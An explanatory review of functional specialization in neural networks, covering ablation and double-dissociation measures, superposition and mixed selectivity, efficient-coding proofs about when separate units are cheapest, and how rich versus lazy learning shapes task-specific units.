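# Task structure and resource constraints as causes of functional specialization in neural networks

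## What functional specialization means and how it is measured

A neural network shows functional specialization when some of its units matter much more for one task than for others. Neuroscientists use the term for brain regions with narrow functions, such as recognizing faces. When an artificial network learns several tasks, different units may handle different tasks, or most units may contribute to all of them.

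Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained image networks to recognize both faces and objects. The networks developed separate systems for the two, although the design reserved no part of them for faces. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early processing steps stayed general and only the final stages became dedicated to faces. If the systems are separate, disabling the face system's units should ruin face recognition and leave object recognition nearly intact, and disabling the object system's units should do the reverse.

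Neuroscientists are interested in functional specialization in artificial networks because it may help explain why brains have specialized regions. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, propose training networks on chosen tasks for this purpose. People who work with AI models have more practical reasons for their interest. Specialized parts are easier to interpret because researchers can study them separately, and a developer could remove an unwanted capability by deleting the units that produce it.

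### Units, weights and training

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output of unit *i* = *f*( sum over *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ × input *j* )

A common choice of *f* is the ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as input. In an image network, the natural unit is a filter, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. A recurrent network also takes its own activity from the previous time step as input.

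Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent. The network processes an example, a formula scores the error *E* in its answer, and each weight *w* then changes by −η × ∂*E*/∂*w*, a small step in the direction that reduces *E*, where η is the step size. In a task mixture, examples from several tasks alternate, and they all adjust the same weights. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, shows how training on one example can change the error on another. He took a partly trained network that converts spelling to sound and measured its error on the word "tint" while he trained it further on other words. Training on "dint" reduced the error, training on "pint", which has a long vowel, increased it, and training on "comb" made almost no difference. Whole tasks can interact in the same ways, and much of the theory of specialization concerns how these interactions affect shared weights.

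A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, minimizes only this error. The text has no labels separating tasks such as arithmetic and French, so researchers decide how to divide it into tasks, and a different division can lead to a different conclusion about specialization.

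### Wiring, response and function

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defines a system as showing some functional specialization if a particular function consistently recruits only a sub-component of it. This definition concerns what the parts do, so it is distinct from structural modularity, in which connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. Researchers often measure structural modularity with a number called Q. Béna and Goodman (2025) stress the distinction in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, where they found that small networks could have clearly modular wiring but only weakly specialized modules.

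To define functional specialization, they start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. A module carries out a sub-function of a larger job, responds only to certain kinds of input, and has limited access to outside information. Damage to it leaves other modules working. They measure specialization in three ways. *Probing* trains a small extra network to read one task's answer out of a module's activity. *Correlation* measures which input variable the activity tracks. *Ablation* disables the module and records what the network can no longer do. The three measures gave similar trends in their experiments, but the setting was simple, so they may not agree elsewhere.

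Ablation deserves the most weight because the other two measures only show what information is present. A unit that is selective for faces responds more strongly when a face is in view, but later layers may not use that response. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which a picture of a car's speedometer shows how fast the car is going but not what moves it. Conversely, a unit that responds equally to faces and objects may matter only for faces, if only the face output uses it.

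### The ablation index and double dissociation

To ablate a unit, a researcher sets its activity to zero, or to its average, or swaps in its activity from a different input. The network then repeats both tasks. Let *D*(own) be the fall in performance on the task the units supposedly serve, and *D*(other) the fall on the comparison task. The usual index is

( *D*(own) − *D*(other) ) / ( *D*(own) + *D*(other) )

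Suppose disabling a group of units lowers accuracy by 70 percentage points on faces and 10 on objects. The index is (70 − 10) / (70 + 10) = 0.75. It is 1 when accuracy drops only on the units' own task (here, faces), 0 when it drops equally on both, and negative when it drops more on the other task.

Because the index is a ratio, it discards the size of the effect. Drops of 0.7 and 0.1 points also give 0.75. On a test of 1,000 pictures per task, that is seven extra mistakes against one, a difference that chance could easily produce and that is too small to indicate a face system. The index can also rise above its normal maximum of 1 if ablation slightly improves the comparison task, as happens with small effects. A drop of 0.7 and a gain of 0.3, for example, yield 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5. A reported index therefore means little without the raw drops. Those drops are also hard to compare between tasks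 with different chance scores, since a network that guesses among ten digits still scores 10 percent and one that guesses between two options scores 50. Béna and Goodman rescale their measures so that chance counts as 0 and perfect performance as 1.

A high index for one group of units is weak evidence of specialization, because one task may be more fragile than the others. Bullinaria trained networks on regular and irregular mappings, then damaged them by removing units, removing connections, shrinking all the weights or adding noise. Rare and irregular items failed before common and regular ones nearly every time. The network had learned the items that failed first last and least securely, and no part of it was dedicated to them.

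The standard way to rule out that one task is simply more fragile than another is a double dissociation, in which one ablation harms task A and spares task B, and another harms B and spares A. The idea comes from the study of brain injury. Bullinaria cites one patient who could read every regular word and every invented word but only 47 percent of irregular words, and another who could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Each kind of reading survived in one patient while the other kind was impaired, so neither can be more fragile in general.

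*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) turns this into a score that keeps the size of the effect. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative values set to zero. For example, if one ablation lowers performance by 70 points on A and 10 on B, and another lowers it by 60 on B and 20 on A, the score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If all four drops were a hundred times smaller, the ratio indices would stay at 0.75 and 0.50, but this score would fall to 0.004.

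Even a double dissociation can appear without separate systems. Two tasks, A and B, may draw on one shared pool of units but decline at different rates as the pool shrinks. If their performance curves cross, light damage hurts A more and heavy damage hurts B more, so comparing a lightly damaged network with a heavily damaged one can look like evidence of two separate systems. Small networks can also mislead, because when a few units carry most of the signal, losing any one of them causes large changes in performance in arbitrary directions. Bullinaria found that avoiding this can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units (those between input and output). *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-mechanism network in which apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve of performance, so damaging a network in enough ways and reporting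 the most striking pair of results will produce a dissociation.

These objections apply more to careless experiments than to the method itself. Researchers studying artificial networks can use several controls, almost none of which are available to neurologists studying patients. They can ablate the same number of units for each task, compare the results with random ablations of the same size, choose the units on one set of examples and test on another, and repeat the experiment on networks trained from different starting weights.

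Ablation tests whether parts of a network are necessary for a task, and a complementary test keeps only those parts and silences the rest to see whether they are sufficient. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, used this second test on a network that had learned five arithmetic rules, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). They silenced individual weights to score each one's effect on each rule, then kept only the highest-scoring weights for a given rule. The remaining subnetwork retained much of its accuracy on that rule and lost more on the others. The test is useful when a network has backup routes, because removing one route may not noticeably reduce accuracy. It also allows for weights that are among the highest-scoring for several rules.

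### Separation that single units do not show

All of this assumes that the right things to disable are units. They may not be. Take a layer with two units and two tasks. Task A is to report a variable *a*, task B to report a variable *b*, and each variable is +1 or −1 on an independent coin toss. In the "aligned" network, unit 1 carries *a* and unit 2 carries *b*. The "rotated" network turns this activity by 45 degrees:

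unit 1 = (*a* − *b*) / √2  and  unit 2 = (*a* + *b*) / √2

The next layer can undo the rotation exactly. It recovers *a* as (unit 1 + unit 2) / √2 and *b* as (unit 2 − unit 1) / √2, so both networks answer every question correctly. Setting unit 1 of the rotated network to zero changes both recovered values to (*a* + *b*) / 2. This is correct when *a* and *b* are equal, but it is zero when they differ, and the network then has to guess. Accuracy falls to 75 percent on both tasks, and disabling unit 2 instead has the same effect on accuracy.

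| What is disabled | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Index for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned network, unit 1 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Rotated network, unit 1 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Rotated network, unit 2 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Rotated network, the direction that carries *a* | 50% | 100% | 1 |

The last row shows the effect of removing a direction in the joint activity. Subtracting the average of the two units from each of them deletes *a* completely and leaves *b* unchanged. The two are as perfectly separated as in the aligned network, but testing one unit at a time cannot reveal this. Such directions span a subspace, which can carry one function even if no single unit does.

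Only some layers of a network favor aligning functions with individual units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that some representations, such as word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words), can undergo an invertible linear transformation and leave the model identical, provided the inverse is built into the weights that follow. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning in these representations. A function such as the ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately, which favors aligning features with units but does not guarantee it.

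Saha and colleagues use a series of increasingly flexible tests. The first can only sort existing units into groups. The second can rotate the activity, and the third can apply any invertible linear map within a limit on how far it stretches some directions relative to others. In some recurrent networks, the more flexible tests revealed a double dissociation that unit-by-unit ablation had missed. A more flexible search is more likely to find a pattern by chance, so the ablation has to succeed on data not used in the search. Specialization in individual units permits sparse wiring, because later parts of the network need to connect only to the units that serve their task. Specialization in a rotated subspace saves no connections, but someone who knows the rotation can still remove the function.

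### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Each unit in the rotated network responds to both *a* and *b*. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, meaning that a single unit responds to combinations of several task variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex and distinguishes linear from nonlinear mixing. The rotated network mixes *a* and *b* linearly, and a rotation can undo the mixing. A unit that fires only when *a* and *b* are both +1 mixes them nonlinearly, and no rotation can turn it into a unit for *a* alone. Such units are useful when the right answer depends on the combination. For example, no weighted sum of *a* and *b* can determine whether they are equal.

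In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so features share units. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When most features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature looks like weak activity in others. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition works only if features are rare enough that they are seldom active together and the network can tolerate some interference.

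Because the features overlap, ablating one direction of the pentagon also weakens the other four features. The two neighbors, 72 degrees away, keep about 90 percent of their signal, while the two on the far side keep only about 35 percent. If those two belong to another task, performance on that task also drops, and no rotation can prevent this.

Superposition and mixed selectivity often occur together and are easily confused. The rotated network has mixed units without superposition, because it holds two variables in two dimensions. Another network could crowd a thousand language features into one group of units and a thousand image features into another, so that it has superposition within each group but clean specialization between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, so how far any of this describes them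 is unsettled.

### Candidate causes and kinds of evidence

Researchers have proposed four main influences on whether units specialize in different tasks. The first is how separable the tasks are, meaning how independently their relevant variables can vary and how much the intermediate features they need differ. The second is the scarcity of units, connections or activity. The third is the learning regime. In rich learning, the internal features change to fit the task, while in lazy learning they barely change and mainly the final readout adapts. The fourth is the architecture, which can encourage or discourage specialization, for instance by giving each task its own input.

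Three kinds of evidence bear on these influences, and they support different conclusions. A mathematical proof can establish which arrangement is optimal, or which one gradient descent reaches, for any network that satisfies its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether real networks satisfy them. Controlled training experiments come closer to real networks. Researchers change one condition, hold the rest fixed and see whether specialization appears. This identifies a cause, but only at the scale and on the tasks tested. Studies of finished language models examine the systems people use, but they can only describe how those systems are organized, because no training condition was varied on its own.

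Researchers can intervene on a finished model or on its training. Ablating units in a finished model tests whether they produce a behavior. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends artificial networks for this kind of causal question. Ablation doesn't show why the model came to be organized that way. For a language model, learning that requires changing the pretraining and training the model again, which takes far more compute.

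## Theory of efficient codes: when separate units are the cheapest solution

The aligned and rotated networks in the earlier two-unit example answered every question correctly, so the tasks alone gave no reason to put one variable in each unit. Penalizing activity provides a reason. The efficient coding hypothesis in neuroscience holds that neurons carry the information an animal needs using as little energy as possible. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that under certain conditions the most energy-efficient code gives each unit a single variable. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, then worked out which data make this true.

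A code is *separate* if each unit depends on at most one variable, and *mixed* otherwise. Both papers concern variables, which are not quite the same as tasks. If each task requires a different variable, a separate code produces functional specialization, because disabling a unit impairs only one task. If two tasks require the same variable, the units that encode it serve both tasks.

### The optimization problem

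Let *s* be the list of variables at one data point and *z* the list of unit activities. Dorrell and colleagues look for the code that minimizes

average of ‖*z*‖² + λ ( ‖*W*‖² + ‖*R*‖² )

subject to three conditions at every data point:

*z* = *W s* + *b*,  *s* = *R z* + *c*,  *z* ≥ 0

- ‖*z*‖² is the sum of the units' squared activities. It stands for the energy spent on firing.
- ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared weights from the variables to the units, and ‖*R*‖² is the same sum for the readout weights.
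- λ sets the price of weights relative to activity.
- *b* and *c* are constant offsets. They cost nothing directly, but a larger *b* raises activity.
- The first condition makes each unit a weighted sum of the variables plus an offset. The second requires a linear readout to recover every variable exactly. The third keeps activity from falling below zero.

There must also be more units than variables. Without the weight cost, the activities could shrink toward zero while ever larger readout weights compensated. In their proofs, Whittington and colleagues prevented this by fixing either the total variance of the units or the size of the readout weights.

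Two of these ingredients have close counterparts in machine learning. The ReLU keeps activity non-negative, and weight decay, a standard training penalty, keeps weights small. Direct penalties on activity are less common, as Whittington and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why a floor at zero favors separate units

When every variable is shifted so that its average is zero, a unit's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its offset *b*. Rotating a code leaves the total variance unchanged but can change the offsets.

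Suppose a mixed unit has activity 0.8*s*₁ − 0.6*s*₂ + *b*, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are independent variables that each range from −1 to 1. Sometimes *s*₁ is −1 while *s*₂ is 1, and the weighted sum falls to −1.4. The offset *b* must therefore be at least 1.4 to keep the activity from going negative, which adds 1.4² = 1.96 to the activity penalty. If two units carry 0.8*s*₁ and 0.6*s*₂ separately, their offsets are 0.8 and 0.6, which add only 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The total variance is unchanged, so the split lowers the penalty by 0.96.

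Whittington and colleagues derived the general formula. If each independent variable ranges from −*a* to *a* with variance σ², and the units' total variance is *C*, the lowest possible activity cost is

(1 + *a*²/σ²) *C* + *a*² × sum of |*M*ⱼₖ| |*M*ⱼₗ|

where *M*ⱼₖ is the weight of variable *k* in unit *j*, and the sum covers every unit and every ordered pair of different variables. The first term is the same for all codes with that variance. The second is zero only when no unit combines two variables.

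Both assumptions are necessary. If activity could be negative, units would need no offset, and the activity penalty would depend only on the variance, which rotation does not change. If activity were not penalized, a rotated code could use large offsets with no disadvantage. The weight penalty does not distinguish rotated from unrotated codes, because it is lowest whenever the variables' weight vectors are at right angles, and rotation preserves right angles. Brains may have other constraints that do distinguish them, such as the resources needed for long connections, which *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) discusses.

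Whittington and colleagues checked this in networks with one hidden layer of 188 units, trained on 200,000 examples built from six independent variables. Networks with a non-negativity constraint, an activity penalty and a weight penalty represented the variables in separate units. Removing any one of the three produced units that mixed variables.

Activation sparsity does not have the same effect, although a ReLU also sets many activities to zero. A common sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of absolute activities. For two independent variables distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and units whose activity can be negative, that sum averages 1.00 in the aligned code and 0.94 in the rotated one, so the penalty is lower when the units mix the variables. Whittington and colleagues found no separation in their simulations with this penalty or with a similar one on weights.

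By contrast, when exactly one of several equally likely categories is present at a time and the readout must identify it, their proof shows that each unit encodes at most one category. A sparsity penalty produced the same result in simulation. Task identity is such a category when every example belongs to one task, but the proof applies only if the readout must identify the task.

### Range independence

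Whittington and colleagues assumed that the variables are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about another. But the offset argument requires only that the variables sometimes reach their extremes together, and Dorrell and colleagues turned this into an exact condition.

Let *s̄* be the variables after subtracting their averages, with signs flipped where necessary so that each variable's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The cheapest code is separate if and only if every weight vector *w* that combines two or more variables satisfies

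(min *w*·*s̄*)² + sum of *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ cov(*s*ⱼ, *s*ₖ) > sum of (*w*ⱼ min *s̄*ⱼ)²

Here "min" is the lowest value in the data, "cov" is the covariance, and the first sum covers ordered pairs of different variables. The left side minus the right side equals the activity penalty for one mixed unit minus the penalty for its separated parts. The left side contains the mixed unit's squared offset and the variance that correlation adds or removes, and the right side contains the squared offsets of the parts. The weight penalty, λ, does not appear on either side.

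The proof works in two directions. If the inequality always holds, splitting any mixed unit reduces activity, and a separate code also has the lowest weight penalty. If it fails for some *w*, adding a weak unit with those weights to a separate code and shrinking the other units slightly also reduces activity. This reduction grows with the square of the new unit's strength, while the added weight penalty grows with the fourth power, so a weak enough unit always lowers the total.

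Under a corollary on range independence, the lowest-cost code is separate even when the variables are correlated, provided the data include every combination of their highest and lowest values. Suppose two variables take the values −1 and 1 with a correlation of 0.9, and all four combinations occur. The unit (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2 + √2 has a cost of 2.1, against 2.0 for its separated parts. With no correlation its cost would be 3.0, so correlation shrinks the advantage of separation without reversing it.

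### A worked example

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ each be −1 or 1. We compare three codes in which the squared weights from each variable add up to 1.

- Separate: 1 − *s*₁ and 1 − *s*₂.
- Rotated: (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, each plus the smallest offset that keeps it non-negative.
- Three-unit: 0.866(1 − *s*₁), 0.866(1 − *s*₂) and a weaker mixed unit, 0.5(*s*₁ + *s*₂), plus its smallest offset.

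In the first case, all four corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are equally common. Each unit of the separate code is 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, so its average squared activity is 2, and the total for the code is 4. Each rotated unit needs an offset of √2 and takes the values 0, √2, √2 and 2√2, so its average squared activity is 3, and the total is 6. In the three-unit code, the two separate units together contribute 3 and the mixed unit, with an offset of 1, contributes 1.5, for a total of 4.5.

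If (−1, −1) is removed and the other three points are equally common, each separate unit is 0 at two points and 2 at the third, which gives a total of 8/3 for the two units. The mixed unit in the three-unit code no longer needs an offset, because *s*₁ + *s*₂ never falls below zero. It now contributes 1/3 and the other two units together contribute 2, for a total of 7/3.

| Code | Activity cost, four corners | Activity cost, one missing | Weight cost | Total, four corners | Total, one missing |
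|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 6.67 |
| Rotated | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| Three-unit | 4.50 | 2.33 | 4.13 | 8.63 | 6.47 |

With λ = 1, the separate code has the lowest total for four corners, but the code containing a mixed unit has a lower total for three. The fully rotated code still doesn't have the lowest total for three corners, because its second unit, (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, requires the same offset as before.

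The theorem gives the same answer. With four corners, the covariance is zero and each variable's minimum is −1, so the condition becomes (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|)² > *w*₁² + *w*₂², which holds whenever both weights are non-zero. With three corners, each variable runs from −2/3 to 4/3 after centering and flipping, and the covariance is −4/9. If both weights are −1/√2, the left side is 2/9 − 4/9 = −2/9 and the right side is 4/9, so the condition fails.

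The mixed unit in the three-point case is active only when both variables are 1. It is mixed with respect to *s*₁ and *s*₂, but a researcher who treated the three possible situations as categories would call it specialized for one of them.

### Where the linear assumption matters

These proofs assume that activity is a linear function of the variables plus an offset. The published version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem omitted that assumption, and their correction includes a counterexample. They rotate two variables into *u* and *v*, then use four units, none of which needs an offset, to carry the positive and negative parts of each. Every unit is mixed, yet the code has a cost of 2/3, half that of the best linear code with readout weights of the same size. An unrotated version has the same cost, so separate and mixed codes are again tied when units are paired this way.

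Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when such pairs are more efficient than one kind of unit for encoding a single non-negative variable. One kind is more efficient when the probability that the variable is zero exceeds the squared mean divided by the mean square.

The range theorem also extends to networks that receive linear mixtures of the variables. If two variables enter the input along overlapping directions, the weight penalty pushes their codes to overlap too. Input mixing can therefore mix variables that would otherwise separate, though in some datasets it separates variables that would otherwise mix. Range independence therefore does not guarantee separation when the inputs mix the variables.

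### Tests in nonlinear and recurrent networks

Dorrell and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in networks that the theorem does not cover. They scored each unit by how much its activity revealed about one variable when all the others were known. This keeps a unit that encodes only one variable from being scored as mixed because that variable is correlated with others.

One network had 81 inputs, 25 ReLU hidden units and two outputs. Its input was one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, and it was trained to output both shape and position, with penalties on activity and weights. When the data included all 81 combinations, different hidden units handled shape and position. Without the penalties and the ReLU, units mixed the two. The separation remained when a single example was removed from one corner of the table of combinations, but broke down when more were removed from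 that corner. It also remained when examples were removed along the diagonals, including one from each corner.

Removing the corners of the data's range also caused more mixing than comparable correlations did in two other experiments. One used a nonlinear network that compressed and reconstructed three variables with 21 values each. The other used a network that restricted each unit to ten activity levels, with 12,288 images that varied in six ways. The image network did not use the theorem's exact objective, so its result is evidence of a pattern broader than the theorem.

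Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent ReLU networks with 16 units to produce two waves. The networks separated the waves when the ratio of their frequencies was irrational and mixed them when one frequency was double the other. The difference depends on which extreme values the waves can reach together. When cos(*t*) is −1, cos(2*t*) is 1, so these waves never reach their minimum together. Waves with an irrational ratio eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. The networks also separated waves with ratios such as 3:2, because the gaps in the data were too small to make mixing more efficient.

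A navigation experiment separated the effects of correlation and range more directly. Linear recurrent networks tracked their own position and displacement from a reward in a 3 × 3 environment. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was in one of two fixed places. Position and reward stayed in separate units as the share of rooms with fixed reward locations rose. Units mixed them only when every room was of this kind, so some combinations of position and displacement never occurred. Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why rewards distorted the spatial code of rodent neurons in one experiment and left it purely spatial in another.

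They also showed how a researcher can mistake separate units for mixed ones. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each unit encoded the position of one object. When the analysis left out the third object, the units encoding it appeared to respond to both of the others. *INTENSE* (2026) found a similar effect in recordings from animals. Many neurons looked mixed under traditional analysis, but most carried information about a single variable after the analysis controlled for correlations in behavior.

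The theorem requires perfect readout, so a corner counts however rarely it occurs. Dorrell and colleagues tested this by sampling one corner of a square only 1 percent of the time. The code stayed separate when the penalty for errors was high, but with a lower penalty it became mixed and produced errors at the rare corner. In practice, then, a corner affects the code only if it occurs often enough or if errors there are penalized heavily enough.

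### The argument for mixed units

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) makes the best-known case for mixed selectivity, based on neurons in the prefrontal cortex. The argument concerns what a linear readout can compute. Miller and Fusi (2013) illustrate it with a task in which an animal sees two pictures and must respond only if they form a matching pair. With two options for each picture, the answer depends on the product *s*₁*s*₂.

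If one unit carries *s*₁ and another carries *s*₂, the four situations form the corners of a square. The matching pairs lie on one diagonal and the mismatched pairs on the other, so no straight line separates them. A linear readout can produce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no labelings of the corners, but this task requires one of the remaining two. Adding a unit that carries *s*₁*s*₂ moves the points out of the plane to the corners of a tetrahedron, where a linear readout can produce all 16 labelings. With three binary variables, a linear readout can produce 104 of the 256 labelings from separate units and all 256 from a full set of combination units.

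The dimensionality of a code is the number of independent directions that its activity patterns span. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that mixed units raise dimensionality and so let a simple readout generate a huge number of responses, while highly specialized units rule out many responses that depend on several variables. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because linear mixing, such as a rotation, adds no dimensions. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, linear mixing lacks these advantages and is only marginal in neural recordings.

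The two theories differ mainly in what they require the readout to recover. Dorrell and colleagues' cost calculation gives a different answer if the readout must also recover *s*₁*s*₂. Three separate units, one for each quantity, have an activity cost of 6. Four units that each fire at strength 2 in one of the four situations have an activity cost of 4 and the same weight cost. Each pair of the three quantities takes all four combinations of extreme values, but the three together take only four of the eight possible combinations, so range independence fails. Efficient coding therefore favors mixed units in the same task that Miller and Fusi use to argue for them. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mouse recordings that fit this solution, in which neurons responded to single trial types during a navigation task of the same form.

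Noise is another reason for neurons to mix variables. The efficient-coding problem has no noise, but *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* shows that nonlinear mixed codes can transmit information more reliably through noisy neurons, even without a linear readout. But mixing can hurt generalization. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) explains that random high-dimensional activity is flexible but generalizes poorly, unlike codes that keep variables apart. How much brains use nonlinear mixing is unsettled. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in either the dorsolateral prefrontal or the posterior parietal cortex.

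The case for separate units is strongest when the variables can take any combination of values, the outputs are linear in them, activity is heavily penalized and noise is low, while mixed units are favored most when outputs depend on combinations of variables, noise is high or some combinations never occur. Different layers of one network can meet different conditions. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers to recover linear combinations of variables. With linear inputs, every layer separated the variables. When they cubed the inputs, so that the network first had to undo this distortion, early layers mixed the variables and later layers separated them.

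### From the cheapest code to a trained network

An optimality proof compares finished codes without following gradient descent from its starting weights, so it cannot show that training reaches the cheapest code or how long that would take. The difference in cost may also be small. In the three-point example, the mixed code's total cost is only 3 percent below the separate code's, and reducing errors matters much more during training than either cost.

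*Convex Efficient Coding* partly addresses this by proving that, for a family of related problems with more units than data points, any locally best solution is also globally best. But the result applies to the table of similarities between activity patterns, whereas gradient descent changes weights. Optimizing that table directly is also computationally intractable in general. With fewer units than data points, the guarantee no longer holds in general, so a network could settle on a code that is only locally best.

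## Theory of learning: how starting weights and gradient descent decide between shared and separate units

A network can usually fit its training data with many settings of its weights. Tasks share units in some settings and use separate units in others, and gradient descent reaches only one setting. Theorists have linked the outcome to the size of the starting weights, which affects how much the hidden units change during training, and to how fast gradient descent learns each solution.

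### Rich and lazy learning

Take the smallest network with two layers of weights. An input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, reaches one hidden unit through a weight *w*, and the hidden unit reaches the output through a readout weight *v*. There is no ReLU, so the output is *vwx*. The network has to copy its input, which it does when *vw* = 1. If the error is ½(1 − *vw*)², gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

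rate for *w* = *v*(1 − *vw*)  and  rate for *v* = *w*(1 − *vw*)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so if *w* starts at 3 and *v* at 0, *v* moves quickly and *w* hardly moves. When the steps are very small, *w*² − *v*² stays constant throughout training, which determines where both weights end up.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Relative time to reach 95% of the correct output |
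|---|---|---|
| *w* = 3, *v* = 0 | *w* = 3.02, *v* = 0.33 | 1 |
| *w* = 0.01, *v* = 0 | *w* = 1.00, *v* = 1.00 | about 20 |

The large starting weight produces lazy learning, in which the input weight changes by less than 1 percent and nearly all the change is in the readout. The small starting weight produces rich learning, in which the input weight grows a hundredfold. Rich learning is slow at first because both weights are tiny and each limits how fast the other grows. The relative size of the two starting weights also matters. If *v* had started at 3 and *w* at 0, most of the change would have been in the input weight.

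In a lazy network with many hidden units, each unit keeps roughly the random input weights it started with. It therefore responds to a random mixture of inputs, and the readout learns to combine these mixtures. Specialized units can appear only by chance. In a rich network, the errors on the tasks reshape the input weights, so units can become selective for what a task requires, although they may still serve several tasks.

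### One image, two tasks

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) varied the starting weights of a network that judged the same images in two ways. Each image showed a blurred blob at one position on a 5 × 5 grid. The correct output depended on the blob's horizontal position in task A and its vertical position in task B. The network had 25 pixel inputs, two inputs for the current task, 100 ReLU hidden units and one output. They drew the initial input weights at scales from 0.01 (rich) to 3 (lazy), kept the starting scale of the readout weights fixed, and trained 30 networks at each setting.

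As in the small example, the input weights changed much more in rich networks, while the readout weights changed substantially in all networks. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks were more robust to noisy inputs. Rich networks also kept their full accuracy when the researchers reduced their hidden activity to its three main directions, whereas lazy networks needed eight.

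Lazy and rich networks also arranged their hidden activity differently. Each combination of image and task can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per hidden unit. In lazy networks, the points for each task kept the grid layout of the images, while in rich networks the grid was flattened along the dimension irrelevant to the task. In task A, for example, two blobs at the same horizontal position but different heights produced nearly the same activity in a rich network. The direction that encoded horizontal position in task A was also orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that encoded vertical position in task B, which lets a readout use one variable without picking up the other.

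The ReLU makes this possible by acting as a gate. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 1 from the task A input, −1 from the task B input and 0.5 from the horizontal position, which runs from −2 to 2. During task A its summed input lies between 0 and 2, and the ReLU passes it on. During task B the sum lies between −2 and 0, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The unit's output therefore varies with horizontal position only in task A, where that position is relevant. Flesch and colleagues found that training gave many units weights of opposite sign from the two task inputs, although such gates weren't built into the networks.

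In rich networks, up to about 60 percent of hidden units were active in only one task. Disabling all of these task-specific units reduced accuracy to about 70 percent, roughly what a network would score with one decision boundary for both tasks. Disabling the units that were active in both tasks did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers disabled only the units specific to either task, performance fell on that task but not the other, which is a double dissociation. In lazy networks, it made little difference which group they disabled.

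Starting weights also affected which units specialized. Units that began with strong positive weights from both task inputs tended to stay active in both tasks. Networks with a large starting scale began in the lazy regime, but adding a weight-decay penalty moved them into the rich regime.

### Orthogonal representations without separate units

Orthogonal task representations do not require separate units, as the rotated two-unit network described earlier shows. Flesch and colleagues identified the geometry of their networks from the distances between activity patterns, and rotating the activity leaves every distance unchanged. The geometry alone is therefore compatible with both shared and separate units. The evidence for separate units in their rich networks comes from the single-unit responses and the ablations.

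In the brain-scanning experiment, people learned to decide whether to plant pictured trees in two virtual gardens. Leaf density determined success in one garden and branch density in the other. Scans of 31 participants showed the orthogonal pattern in prefrontal, parietal and mid-cingulate cortex, while activity in early visual cortex mostly tracked branch density in both gardens. Participants with a more orthogonal pattern also followed the correct boundaries more closely in their choices. But each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the scans cannot show whether the two tasks used different neurons.

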